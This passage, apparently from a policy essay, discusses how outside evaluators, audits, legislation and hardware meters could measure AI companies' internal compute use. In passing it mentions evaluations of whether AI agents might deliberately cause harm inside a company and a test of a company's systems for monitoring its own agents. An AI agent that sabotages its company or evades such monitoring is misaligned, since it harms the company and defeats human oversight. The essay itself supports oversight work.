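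METR thus published its conclusions without all the supporting evidence, as it later did with its examination of Anthropic. The spring report also covered whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside a company, which an evaluator can study without adding up all internal use. METR's *Featured Research* lists other published reviews, including a test of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents. So outside reviewers' findings reach the public, but a company that dislikes them can refuse the next voluntary review.

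An embedded evaluator could break down the residual without revealing much by publishing four rounded percentages each quarter. These would show how much chip time went to customers, training, experiments and AI tools for staff. If the staff share rose after a limit on customers took effect, the public would at least know to look at staff use, but it would also need the total chip time.

A company could not refuse an audit required by law. Illinois, whose rules Singer and colleagues trace back to SB 53, includes outside audits in its approach. Such audits help measure total use only if the auditor examines chip records. An auditor checking whether a company follows its own safety framework may never need those records, and a published statement that the company complied would not show how much it uses AI internally.

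Two federal bills from the summer of 2026 would give the government earlier warning of danger but, like the state laws, no count of AI use. Fist, Khan and colleagues explain in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the FRONTIER Act would have developers send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on internal models that can speed up AI research, even if the company never releases them.

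### Small models on consumer hardware

Even perfect records from every data centre would miss models that people run on laptops and home computers. Rahman and Tajdari tested their detector on consumer chips, but note that verification proposals generally leave such hardware out. Including it would mean monitoring an enormous number of private machines to find a tiny amount of computation.

The scan of open Ollama servers described earlier found about 23,000 that stayed online. If each ran a model with 8 billion parameters and wrote 200 phishing emails a day, at 500 tokens each, together they would produce 4.6 million emails a day using about 3.7 × 10^19 operations. The company in the worked example performs 70,000 times as many operations in a day. Changing its assumed utilisation by one percentage point would shift its estimated daily total by more than 2,000 times the computation used for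 all the phishing emails.

Computation is a reasonable measure for training runs and large groups of agents because they need many chips. It is a bad measure of harm from tasks that a small model can do. As small models improve, they may be able to do more of the dangerous tasks.

### Secrecy, privacy and control over chips

Companies have good reasons to keep their chip use secret. If a company suddenly moved chips from serving customers to training, a rival could infer that a new model is coming. Fist and colleagues think this problem is manageable, since the leading companies probably already know most of the general technical facts about one another's work. They propose that companies keep some details of new breakthroughs private and share information about research automation voluntarily, with legal duties only for matters such as risk management and incidents. Rounded quarterly shares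 of chip use seem unlikely to help a competitor much, particularly when the press already reports how much companies spend on research and on customers.

Measuring equipment can reveal more than an inspector needs to know. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers used physical signals to recover a model's design and weights. This risk is a good reason to choose the slowest meter that works. A site meter that takes a few readings a second should expose far less than probes on each chip that take millions, and it is easier to install.

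Users' privacy is less of an obstacle. Chip counts, power readings and built-in sensors don't record what anyone typed. Embedded evaluators could come across conversations, but they can read job records without access to those conversations. IFP also suggests an AI inspector that would examine sensitive files, report only whether a company broke an agreement, and then erase its memory. Both sides would have to trust that inspector, which is hard when each suspects the other of cheating.

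Outside measurement could either reduce or increase the concentration of power. IFP warns that a company that automates its research could pull far ahead of others with models the public never sees. Measurement would make this harder to conceal. But rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow would protect them from competition, and Fist and colleagues reject measures likely to have that effect. A government that knew the location and use of every advanced chip could also misuse that knowledge against political opponents or foreign customers.

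A meter on a power cable can only record, while secure hardware inside a chip could, with additional features, also stop the chip from running. This difference matters because whoever controlled those features would have leverage over everyone who uses the chips. A government that only wants to know how much AI people use doesn't need the ability to stop chips from running.
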